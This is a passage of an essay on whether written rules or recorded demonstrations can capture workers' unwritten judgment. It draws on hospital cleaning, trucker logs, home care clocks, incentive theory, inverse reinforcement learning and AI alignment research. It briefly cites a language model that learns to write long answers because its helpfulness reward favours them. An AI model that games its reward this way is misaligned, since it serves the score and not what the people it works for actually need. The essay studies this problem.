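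A small experiment in Scotland suggests that extra staffing alone can reduce infections. Stephanie Dancer and colleagues gave two surgical wards one extra cleaner, who worked on each ward in turn for six months and concentrated on frequently touched surfaces. While a ward had the extra cleaner, those surfaces carried about a third fewer microbes and new MRSA infections were about 27% lower. The infection figure is imprecise because the experiment covered only two wards. Still, staffing explains the English results better than lost judgment does, because researchers measured the difference in staffing and nobody measured judgment.

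Some written standards have improved cleaning. In a 2008 study of 36 American hospitals, Philip Carling and colleagues marked surfaces such as bed rails, light switches and door handles with a gel that shows up only under ultraviolet light, and later checked whether anyone had wiped it off. At first, cleaners had wiped 48% of the surfaces. After the hospitals trained them and told them their results, the figure rose to 77%.

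Brett Mitchell and colleagues tested a fuller programme in 11 Australian hospitals. The hospitals started it at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. The programme combined training, a standard cleaning technique, gel checks with feedback, and more contact between cleaners and ward staff. The share of frequently touched surfaces that cleaners wiped rose from 55% to 76% in bathrooms and from 64% to 86% in bedrooms. Infections with VRE, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, fell from 0.35 to 0.22 per 10,000 bed-days, but the two other infections the team tracked didn't clearly change. In a trial at 16 hospitals in Ohio, better cleaning also did not reduce infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea.

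Before the checks began, experienced cleaners had missed about half of the marked surfaces in the American hospitals. They had no way to learn from these mistakes, because bacteria are invisible and nobody tells the cleaner when a patient falls ill a week after touching a dirty light switch. Cleaners can see at once whether a joke has upset someone, so they learn tact from experience much better than they learn disinfection. The written list made up for this gap in their judgment, and it needed few exceptions because a light switch needs wiping whoever the patient is.

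### Electronic logs for truckers

American truckers used to record their hours on paper, and some altered the records to suit the trip. Since December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device, which is much harder to falsify. The legal limits on their hours stayed the same, so the mandate was an unusually direct test of holding workers to an existing rule. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

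*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking firms with large ones, many of which had installed electronic logging devices years before the mandate. A change in the weather or the economy should have affected both groups, so if the small firms changed more, the mandate is a likely reason.

Truckers did obey the limits more. Among owner-operators, who run a single truck, inspectors found deliberate violations of the hours rules in 10.6% of roadside inspections before the mandate and 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018, the three researchers report in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* But owner-operators' violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose from 248 a week to 356, an increase of about 43%, compared with 6.5% at the large firms. The published analysis, which the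 University of Arkansas summarises, put the owner-operators' increase at 26%.

Owner-operators also had 11.6% more crashes a week than in the same part of the previous year, while the large firms had slightly fewer. Scott and colleagues conclude more cautiously from their full analysis that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms and may have risen. They call the pattern *offense displacement*, a criminology term for cases where closer monitoring of one offence leads people to commit others instead.

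The best explanation is probably that drivers are paid by the mile or the load. A driver who lost two hours at a loading dock could once hide them in a paper log and drive later into the evening. With an electronic log, he has to cover the same distance in less time or accept less money, so he has a reason to speed. A driver who was over his legal hours also used to have a reason to drive carefully, because a traffic stop could expose him.

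Some judgment was probably lost too. A tired driver could once take a long nap and make up the time afterwards, regardless of the clock. But truckers' sense of fatigue is unreliable, and the crash figures can't show how often they had used that freedom well. Drivers at large firms had also worked with the devices for years and had very few violations. According to MHL News, the rules are easier for them to follow partly because large firms can keep spare trailers at a customer's site. Their drivers swap trailers and leave, while a driver from a small firm waits for someone to load the truck.

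Later evidence has not settled the question. A federal report to Congress found that the share of inspections with at least one hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% four years later. The report could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of the pandemic and other rule changes, according to FreightWaves' *DOT: ‘Confounding factors’ hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*. It also mentions that drivers said the devices had stopped dispatchers from pressing them to break the limits, a benefit that crash counts would miss.

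In September 2020 the government loosened the hours rules, which let researchers study the reverse change. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that federal data showed no significant difference in crash or fatality rates, although the pandemic made this comparison hard to interpret as well. Two newer pilot programmes address drivers' judgment more directly. One lets drivers split their ten hours off duty, and the other lets them pause the 14-hour clock for 30 minutes to three hours. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) describes them as studies of whether more control over schedules reduces fatigue and improves safety. A driver in the second programme could stop when sleepy without losing driving time.

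### Care visits by the minute

Many English councils require home care companies to time visits electronically. Workers dial in from the client's phone when they arrive and when they leave. For Hayes and Moore's *Care in a time of austerity*, researchers interviewed 14 care workers in the south-west of England in 2014 about how the timing affected them.

One worker, Donna, said the set times forced her to leave the washing-up undone or the bins unemptied. She often came back later in the day to finish, and this extra time was neither paid nor recorded. Other workers couldn't or wouldn't do this, and some were embarrassed by the standard of their own work. Another worker, Rita, recalled that a rushed colleague had given a client the wrong medicine. Rita spent hours getting medical help and reassuring the client, and lost her remaining visits that day.

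Under time pressure, the workers first dropped ordinary tasks such as washing-up and bins, which are hardly tacit. They used their judgment to choose tasks that could wait, unlike helping a client who needs the toilet. *When Saving Time becomes Labor* (Bergschöld, 2018) describes something similar among home care workers with "time-saving" technology, who made a practice of saving minutes by keeping visits as short as possible.

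Some workers in Wales also prioritized mandatory tasks and skipped laundry and cleaning. The Welsh Government's *Research Exploring Zero-hours Contracts and ‘Call Clipping’ in Domiciliary Care* (2026) surveyed 188 care workers. Of these, 29% said they always or very frequently had to leave visits early, and 27% said they never did. One care provider gave an example that does involve tacit judgment. A client with dementia may not know that he is hungry, so a worker sometimes sits down and eats her own sandwiches with him to get him to eat. If she serves his dinner and leaves, he may decide that the plate belongs to someone else, though the record would show a meal served either way.

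In 2016 the US Congress passed a law requiring electronic verification of home care visits paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. Some clients who needed the toilet when the worker arrived had to wait until she had logged in. One worker used to come an hour later if her client was still at a church event, and wrote the usual time on the paper timesheet. Under the new system, coming late would have made her look unreliable.

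Another worker said that on a paper timesheet she would put down 4:00 and stay until 4:15 if she was in the middle of cleaning out the refrigerator. With the electronic log, she had to stop to sign out at the exact time, and then she usually finished the task. The log records the time more accurately than her timesheet did, but it leaves out the work she did after signing out.

Logs that record a worker's location can also affect where the client goes. Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* (2021) describes a client, Kevin, and his care worker, Melissa, who stopped for a meal on the way home from a doctor's appointment that had run late. Melissa clocked out to eat, and the next morning her agency called to ask why she had done so at Pizza Hut. In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a third of respondents said they had stayed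 home more often since the checks began. The council opposed the system, so unhappy users may have been more likely to answer. Mateescu (2024), in *Working against the Clock*, also concludes from interviews that the system constrains clients' daily movements.

Verification solves a real problem. Federal investigators had opened more than 200 cases of fraud, harm or neglect in these care programmes in about four years. Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed thought the system made workers arrive on time, which is especially useful to a client with dementia who can't check this themselves.

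The English case is harder to interpret because the logged time also determined pay. Councils were short of money and used the logs to pay only for minutes spent in clients' homes. Two councils saved the equivalent of 10% of their budgets for buying adult social care. Workers lost pay when a visit overran, and a worker who arrived 15 minutes late for a half-hour visit could be paid for only the remaining 15. Payment for contact time alone remains common in Britain. Homecare Voices' *Behind closed doors* surveyed 511 current and former care workers and found that 72% were paid this way.

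An earlier study suggests that pay mattered more than timing. In *When Caring and Surveillance Technology Meet*, Brown and Korczynski (2010) studied three British councils that monitored their own home care staff. The workers became less committed to their employer but kept making extra efforts for clients. Hayes and Moore point out that these workers had secure pay and hours whatever the technology recorded. If timing alone destroyed good judgment, we would expect the council workers to have lost it. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies used different methods and took place several years apart.

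None of these studies measured how clients' health changed after the clocks arrived, for example in weight, falls or hospital admissions. Most of the evidence comes from people describing their own work or care.

### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule, employees do what the rules require and nothing more, usually as a protest. In 1968 the American air traffic controllers' union told its members to keep aircraft as far apart as the manual said. Controllers had been letting planes fly closer together at busy times, so enforcing the manual's distances caused long delays. In 1973 staff of Japan's national railway, who had no right to strike, slowed the trains by following safety rules to the letter. That March, stranded commuters rioted at Ageo station, north of Tokyo.

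The best-known postal example is less certain. According to union pamphlets, Austrian postal workers followed a rule requiring them to weigh every item, even letters that were obviously light enough, and within two days the office was full of unweighed mail. The pamphlets give no figures, and the story may have been exaggerated in retelling.

In 1972 British railway unions told their members to follow the rules strictly and refuse overtime. The Court of Appeal held that this broke the workers' contracts. One of the judges, Lord Justice Roskill, thought every such contract contained an unwritten term that employees would not obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupted the railway. On this view, the railway paid workers partly to interpret its rules sensibly, although this duty was not in the rule book.

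The delays, however, are a poor measure of what judgment normally contributes. Workers in a dispute want to cause trouble, and they use their knowledge of the job to choose the most disruptive reading of each rule. Many also refuse overtime, so some trains don't run because they have no driver. Controllers who space aircraft by the manual may be making flights safer, which would mean their usual judgment trades some safety for speed.

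The economist Alexandre Mas made one of the few careful measurements related to working to rule. He studied Caterpillar, a maker of construction machinery whose workers worked to rule during a long dispute in the 1990s. Mas compared machines built at the affected plants with similar machines built elsewhere or at calmer times. Those from the dispute sold for less at auction years later, and he put the total loss in value at $400 million or more. But the dispute also included strikes, during which managers and replacement workers built some of the machines. His results show that angry workers and inexperienced substitutes build worse machines, but not how much of the loss came from following instructions exactly.

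### How large the effect is

The gel checks and the care clocks both held workers to a written standard, but they checked very different things. An inspector with an ultraviolet lamp looks at the bed rail itself, and a clean bed rail is close to what the hospital wants. A visit log shows only that a worker was in the house. The Australian hospitals also gave cleaners training and feedback, whereas the English councils used their logs to pay for fewer minutes. Truckers' logs fall between the two. They are a rough check on fatigue from long hours, which is a real cause of crashes, but drivers were still paid by distance.

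A written standard therefore seems most likely to help when the same action is right in nearly every case, when someone checks the result, and when workers don't lose money by doing the job properly. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

The evidence doesn't support any particular figure for the value of tacit judgment. Even if lost judgment explained the whole difference in MRSA between English hospitals, which is unlikely, it would account for about three cases a year in a large hospital. That figure would still leave out most of what the cleaners in the field studies used their judgment for. Luke, for example, cleaned the comatose patient's room a second time to comfort the father, which had no bearing on infection, and hospitals don't record that kind of benefit.

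These studies may also understate what would happen if the workers' judgment were missing. Although their employers had tightened the written description of the job, the women still knew what their clients needed and did it in their own time. Donna went back to do the washing-up, and the American worker finished cleaning the refrigerator after she had logged out. A machine that had learned the job only from the logs would have no basis for doing this extra work.

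## Theory of what instructions and observed behaviour can convey

Workers such as Donna could make up for a poor description of the job because they knew what the job was for. A developer has to get that knowledge into a machine by telling it what to do or by showing it people at work. Economists and philosophers have long studied how much an instruction can convey, and computer scientists have more recently studied how much an observer can learn from behaviour. Their results help show which omissions more effort would repair.

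### Contracts with gaps

In economics, a complete contract specifies what the parties must do, and what they receive, in every situation that could arise. Real contracts cover far fewer situations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete contract in which a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Yet neither party expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

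Contracts have gaps partly because people can't foresee everything, and partly because drafting a term for every remote possibility would cost more than it was worth. Some terms would also be impossible to enforce. A hospital could promise its cleaners a bonus for tact, but no court could establish how tactful a cleaner had been. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge settle it.

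Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argue that an AI system's objective is an incomplete contract too, for much the same reasons. Designers don't think of the vase, or they stop adding terms because engineering time is expensive, or they want something that nobody knows how to turn into a score. On this view, faulty objectives are normal and don't imply careless design.

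People can work under incomplete contracts because they also draw on rules outside the contract. Suppose an employer hires someone to carry boxes across a room and pays her by the box. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round one if it is in her path. She knows that the employer could charge her for the breakage or fire her, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Lord Justice Roskill relied on one when he held that railway workers had agreed not to obey the rule book unreasonably. A robot that receives points for moving boxes has the equivalent of the written contract but none of these outside rules.

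Giving the robot a list of social norms would not help much, because norms vary too much with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless the injured people consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose instead that developers build systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions. They point out that children understand by about age three that rules depend on context.

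This proposal would cover only some of the judgments in the field studies. A machine that could predict condemnation would not break the vase or vacuum beside someone crying on the phone. But Luke's second cleaning went beyond anything others could have demanded of him, since nobody would have condemned him for politely telling the father that he had already cleaned the room. Communities also sometimes condemn good judgment and tolerate bad. Charlayne's supervisor told her off for letting a family sleep, while staff at the Toy Warehouse laughed at the idea of giving a Black customer the benefit of the doubt.

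Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the same theory to language models. One of their examples is a model that learns to write long answers because its reward for helpfulness happens to favour them. They also warn against taking the comparison with contracts too literally, because a contract has two clearly defined parties, and the comparison therefore draws attention to what the developer wants and away from everyone else the system affects. In hospital cleaning, for example, the contract is between the hospital and a company or a cleaner. Patients have no part in writing it, although most of the judgments that cleaners described were for the patients' benefit. Stanczak and colleagues want affected people to help decide what models should aim for. That would bring in the patients' wishes, but patients mostly don't know what cleaners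 know about doing the job.

### A cleaner's eight hours

Even a worker who knows the unwritten terms may neglect them if her pay depends on something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further, giving her classes the answers to questions on a state test to improve her own rating.

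In a simple form of their model, a worker divides her time between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Her pay is

$$w = \alpha x + \beta$$

where *x* is her measured performance, *α* is the bonus for each unit of it and *β* is a fixed wage. The model includes an assumption that older theories of pay left out, which is that people will do a certain amount of work willingly without a bonus. Up to that limit, the worker doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she follows the employer's wishes.

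Suppose a cleaner works eight hours. She spends *f* hours on floors, which the hospital scores, and *p* hours on patients, which it doesn't. Time on patients includes talking and waiting for someone to cross a wet corridor. Let the value of her day to the hospital be *f* × *p*, so a day missing either kind of work is worth nothing. The best division is four hours of each, for a value of 16.

On a fixed wage, she divides the day equally because the hospital asks her to. If the hospital adds a bonus of ten cents for each hour's worth of clean floor, every hour with patients costs her ten cents, so she spends all eight hours on floors. Her score doubles from 4 to 8, and the value of her day falls from 16 to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that an employer should pay no bonus for the measured task if the unmeasured task is essential and time spent on one task is time lost to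 the other. This can be true even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

Real cleaners would not abandon their patients for ten cents. To make the example more realistic, suppose that the cleaner gets satisfaction from both kinds of work. She values each hour on floors at $2, and *p* hours with patients at 10*p* − *p*² dollars, so that each further hour with patients adds less than the one before. With a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour on floors, she chooses *p* to maximise

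$$(b + 2)(8 - p) + 10p - p^2$$

which gives *p* = 4 − *b*/2. Each extra dollar of bonus moves half an hour from patients to floors.

| Bonus per hour on floors | Hours on floors (the score) | Hours on patients | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| $4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| $6 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| $8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a manager might not notice the problem. The first $2 of bonus raises the score by a quarter and does the hospital very little harm. The damage grows with each increase, while the only number the manager sees keeps improving.

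A machine trained only on the floor score is like the cleaner who would abandon patients for ten cents, because it has no concern for patients to weigh against the points. The economists' remedy of dropping the bonus and relying on the cleaner's willingness to do a fair day's work doesn't carry over directly, because a machine without its score has no reason to clean. Something else in its training has to supply the concern for patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a milder lesson for self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward but consideration for other drivers is not. Designers may have to weaken the reward for speed so that it doesn't overwhelm the less reliable reward for consideration.

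Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A hospital might have a robot clean the floors and people look after the patients. That could work well in an empty corridor at night, but less well during the day, because much of a cleaner's judgment concerns how and when to do the measured task. When Mike stopped mopping for a patient who was out walking, that decision was part of mopping, and the hospital couldn't have assigned it to somebody else.

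Bonuses do less harm, and may even help, when doing one task makes the other easier. A cleaner wiping a bed rail is already beside the patient, so a reward for clean bed rails needn't take her away from the bedside. This may be partly why the ultraviolet gel checks did not have the drawbacks of the care workers' clocks.

Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research in which electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when the firms found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food companies usually paid managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. Franchisees also had the long-term value of their restaurants to protect. These patterns have other possible explanations, and they don't show how much unmeasured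 work a given bonus would displace.

### Whether good conduct can be written down

The hospital could try to solve the problem by also scoring the cleaner's attention to patients. It would then need a description of good attention, and the philosopher John McDowell (1979) gives reasons in *Virtue and Reason* to doubt that a complete one is possible. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, similar to a kind of perception. Kindness involves more than being gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes another person's rights matter more. A cleaner may have to disturb a patient who wants to be left alone if the patient in the next bed could slip on a spill.

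McDowell claims that no set of rules can capture this sensitivity. However subtle the rules are, cases will arise where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". A rule based on Luke's second cleaning, for example, would need an exception for relatives who complain every day, but that exception would be wrong if the patient had just died.

McDowell thinks adding more exceptions doesn't solve this, because the importance of each fact depends on the others. His example is someone who misses an enjoyable party to comfort a friend in trouble. Both the party and the friend matter to the person, but a kind person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. With a different friend or a different party, the right choice might be to go to the party, so nobody could rank these concerns in advance for every situation.

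This raises the worry that conduct without a rule behind it is arbitrary. McDowell replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. His earlier answers are consistent with both this continuation and the usual one, 1,002 and 1,004. Other people continue the usual way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same again, which they get from human nature and a common way of life. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, then depending on it is not a weakness peculiar to kindness.

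The same example is also a problem for demonstrations, because a limited number of them leaves open how to go on. But McDowell thinks that teaching by example works. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks about why, and a pupil who shares enough common ground with the teacher can then handle new cases. Lee, the English porter, learned to talk to patients roughly this way. McDowell was writing about people, and his argument leaves open whether a machine trained on human language has enough common ground to learn as Lee did.

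One reply to McDowell is that written principles can be useful without being complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain why an action is right from principles that help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" defines success in the stock market but is useless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is good advice that doesn't define success. Similarly, a new cleaner can learn what to think about from a principle such as "let patients rest where you can", but still needs judgment to decide which spills can wait.

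Another reply, which goes back to W. D. Ross in 1930, is that principles can list the considerations that count without giving the verdict. Having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, though something more important may outweigh it. Hospital ethics has relied heavily on such principles. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, describes how Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook dominates the field, first told readers to weigh four general principles against each other in each case. In later editions they made the principles more specific to avoid conflicts, but readers still had to weigh them when a conflict remained. Furlan himself defends McDowell's view that nobody can list the exceptions to moral principles in any finite or reasonable way.

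Some philosophers deny even that a given consideration always counts in the same direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the humour of a remark may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or irrelevant. The humour of the porter Denzil's joke about a free operation probably counted differently with different patients.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object to McDowell's conclusion on different grounds. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* they describe someone who judges an action wrong because it breaks a promise, right after learning that it saved a life, and wrong again after learning that it caused many more deaths. Each change of mind comes from learning a plain fact. They argue that the actions people call right must share some pattern, since otherwise nobody could learn from a limited number of cases how to judge a new one.

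If they are right, the pattern may still be far too complicated for a checklist. A system with enough examples might learn it anyway, as people learn to recognise faces. McDowell's claim would then be a more serious problem for rubrics than for demonstrations. The claim also applies to only some of what the field studies found, since habits such as smelling the milk are easy to write down.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

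Demonstrations avoid the need to put good conduct into words, but a recording contains only what a cleaner did, not what she was trying to achieve. Imitation learning can often work without her goal in familiar situations, but the machine needs it in unfamiliar ones. For example, if the cleaner always turned left outside room 12 to fetch clean water, a machine trained only on her movements has no basis for deciding whether to turn left on another ward.

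Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to recover the purpose behind someone's behaviour. The algorithm starts with a record of that behaviour and a description of the environment (the possible situations, the available actions and their effects). It searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns points to situations and actions, under which the behaviour would have been a good way to earn points. The machine can then use this function to plan its own actions, including in situations where nobody has demonstrated anything.

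Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this in 2000. One difficulty was that a reward function that gives zero points for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. They excluded such functions by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives, but many different rewards can still fit the same behaviour.

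Some of these differences are harmless, such as doubling all the points, which doesn't change which action is best. Others matter a great deal. A cleaner who mops quietly round an occupied bed may care about the patient's sleep, or she may want to avoid a complaint to her supervisor. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever a patient might complain, but to different behaviour beside a patient who is unconscious. An observer could distinguish them by watching her in more kinds of situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that this works in principle, if the observer can watch someone in a wide enough range of environments and that person always acts in the best way for her goal.

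People don't always act in the best way for their goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this creates a deeper problem. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together these have to produce the observed behaviour *π*:

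$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. A cleaner who waits while a patient sleeps may want the patient to rest and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want to wake the patient and be hopeless at it, or she may want nothing and wait out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so no number of recordings can show which is correct.

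When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't help here, at least if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. The absurd explanation, in which the cleaner wants the opposite and always fails, is about as short as the sensible one, because it only requires a minus sign in front of both parts. The explanation from pure habit is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of human wants and failings would be long, because it would have to describe people's biases in detail.

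The practical danger is that a machine will mistake a constraint or a habit for a wish, a less extreme error than concluding that cleaners are trying to wake patients and failing. Someone who watched aides rush residents through breakfast could conclude that the aides valued speed over kindness, when the home had given them too little time to be kind. A machine that pursued that goal more efficiently than the aides did would rush the residents even more.

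Later results are more encouraging, but they depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. They assume that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities given by a particular formula. Mistakes are then informative, because someone who almost never wakes a patient probably cares more about avoiding it than someone who occasionally wakes one. If people make systematic mistakes, for example because they are always tired at the end of a shift, the formula is wrong and the method can infer the wrong goals. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since studied how far behaviour can depart from such formulas before the inferred goals become unreliable.

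### Two recordings out of a hundred

Recordings of someone's behaviour may contain very little evidence about which goal is correct, even when an observer has only two sensible goals to choose between. Suppose a developer has 100 recordings of a hospital cleaner and considers two goals. The *floor* goal is "clean the floor", and the *quiet* goal is "clean the floor without disturbing the patient". The developer's algorithm initially gives each a probability of 50%.

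In 98 of the recordings, the room is empty. A cleaner with either goal would mop an empty room in the same way, so these recordings leave the probabilities unchanged. In the other two, a patient is asleep and the cleaner waits. Under the quiet goal, she would wait with a probability of 0.9. Under the floor goal, the probability is 0.5, since she might still wait for another reason, such as wanting a rest. If the two occasions are independent, the odds in favour of the quiet goal are

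$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times 1^{98} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^2 = 3.24$$

which is a probability of 3.24 ÷ 4.24, or about 76%. The two recordings contain all of the evidence, and the other 98 contribute nothing.

Suppose that someone preparing the recordings for training cuts both of these as idle time because nothing appears to happen in them. The probability then stays at 50%. A firm building a cleaning robot, for example, might make this cut with good intentions because it wants footage of hands at work.

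How recordings get lost matters a lot. If a faulty camera loses half of them at random, the developer can compensate by filming twice as much. With 10,000 recordings instead of 100, about 200 would show sleeping patients, and even half of those would leave almost no doubt about the quiet goal. But if an editor removes every wait, 10,000 recordings are no better than 100.

Edited recordings can even be misleading. Suppose the cleaner does have the quiet goal and meets ten sleeping patients. She waits for nine of them and, on one rushed morning, mops beside the tenth. The full set of recordings would raise the probability of the quiet goal to about 98%. But an editor cuts the nine waits and keeps the tenth recording because it contains mopping. Going ahead had a probability of 0.1 under the quiet goal and 0.5 under the floor goal, so an algorithm that treats the edited set as complete lowers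 the probability of the quiet goal to about 17%. With more footage of the same cleaner, edited in the same way, the algorithm would assign a higher and higher probability to the conclusion that she doesn't care about disturbing patients.

A simple record of the cuts would prevent much of this loss. Given the information that the editor had removed two recordings because they showed a cleaner waiting beside a sleeping patient, the algorithm could reach 76% without the footage. The loss comes from treating the wait as not working, as a manager might.

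### Prior knowledge, questions and traces

Starting at 50% is unrealistic, because anyone who knows people would already expect a cleaner not to want to wake a patient. If the algorithm starts at 95% for the quiet goal, it favours the right goal before seeing any sleeping patients, and the misleading recording of the rushed morning only lowers its confidence to about 79%. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand each other this way. People agree fairly well about what others want, and since behaviour alone can't support such judgments, they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Language models learn many similar expectations from text.

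Prior knowledge is most useful for judgments that nearly everyone shares. A machine can't use it to work out that Ms. Murphy would rather risk sour milk than give up milk. Prior knowledge may also be wrong, as some of the taxi drivers' expectations about strangers were. A machine with equally strong expectations would need a lot of evidence to correct them, and footage with the relevant moments cut out doesn't provide it.

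A machine could also ask people what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention research on systems that remain uncertain about their objective and therefore have a reason to value human input. In the cleaning example, the answer to "Should I wait if the patient is asleep?" could be more informative than a hundred recordings. If the person answers correctly 95% of the time, whichever goal is right, a single "yes" raises the probability of the quiet goal from 50% to 95%.

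Such questions help only if the machine already considers the possibility it needs to ask about. An algorithm that considers only different ways of cleaning floors will never ask about sleep. Questions also take up people's time and patience. They irritated Mr. Samson, and a robot can't ask a sleeping patient whether she minds being woken without waking her. The answer also depends on who is asked. Managers at the English hospital would have told a robot porter not to talk to patients, as they had told the human porters, but many of the porters would have answered differently if they trusted whoever was asking.

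The remaining suggestion is to infer what people want from the state of their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from the fact that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot enters it. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people must have been walking round it, so they probably want it intact. The algorithm models what people would have done under each possible goal and favours the goals that would have made the room's present state likely. In simple simulated worlds, the robot learned to avoid the vase without being shown or told to.

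A hospital room contains many clues of this kind. Someone has put the patient's glasses within her reach and pulled a chair close to the bed, and a robot that noticed this would know not to tidy them away. The room can also preserve evidence that the recordings lost when they were edited down to their busy moments. But the method requires the robot to know how the room would look if nobody had cared, and many of the judgments in the field studies leave no lasting trace. For example, a mopped floor looks the same whether the cleaner waited for the patient to wake up or mopped at once.

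## Experiments and field data on learning from demonstrations

The strongest evidence that a machine can learn unwritten skill from examples comes from customer-support agents who do their whole job in writing. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 software firm. Customers in such jobs are often hostile.

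### What the best support agents knew

The firm gave its agents an AI assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models, that suggested replies during chats. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past support conversations, giving more weight to those handled by the best agents. Agents could ignore the suggestions and remained responsible for what they sent. The firm introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

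Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the tool. In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

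"Generative AI at Work" uses Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to explain why an AI assistant helped less skilled customer-support agents most. A language model can word a refusal tactfully although no programmer has defined tact for it. The paper suggests that the assistant picked up habits the best agents couldn't have fully explained and passed them on to less skilled ones. Agents who followed its suggestions closely gained more, and weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The most persuasive evidence comes from software outages. Even without suggestions, agents did better than before the tool arrived, especially those who had used it most, so they had apparently learned from it.

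Some of the gain may have been unrelated to the best agents. The tool also improved agents' English, particularly among international staff, and a language model can write fluent, polite English without training on any support chats. But the gains were largest for relatively rare problems. An individual agent seldom meets these, but a model trained on everyone's chats has more examples to learn from.

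Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly measured the number of problems resolved per hour, as *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, also notes. They also looked at customers' tone and how often customers asked for a manager. Both improved, and fewer agents quit. The two customer measures are better than a checklist of smiles because they depend on what customers wrote. But an agent who fixes today's fault without mentioning that it will come back next month could still score well.

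The best agents' work may gradually become less worth copying. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the study reports that top workers followed the tool's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. A later version of the tool would then learn from conversations that the current version had partly written. Companies also generally don't pay top workers for the examples they supply, so the firm has little right to expect its best agents' goodwill.

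Support chats are unusually good training material. They give the model nearly everything the agent read, including the customer's messages, and the firm knows whether the problem was solved. A cleaning log would have shown none of what Luke was responding to when he cleaned the room twice.

### Courtesy in lane changes

Traffic can leave similarly complete records if a camera sees all the cars. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, used such records to find out whether drivers take account of the inconvenience they cause. They described a courteous driver as one who tries to keep this total cost low:

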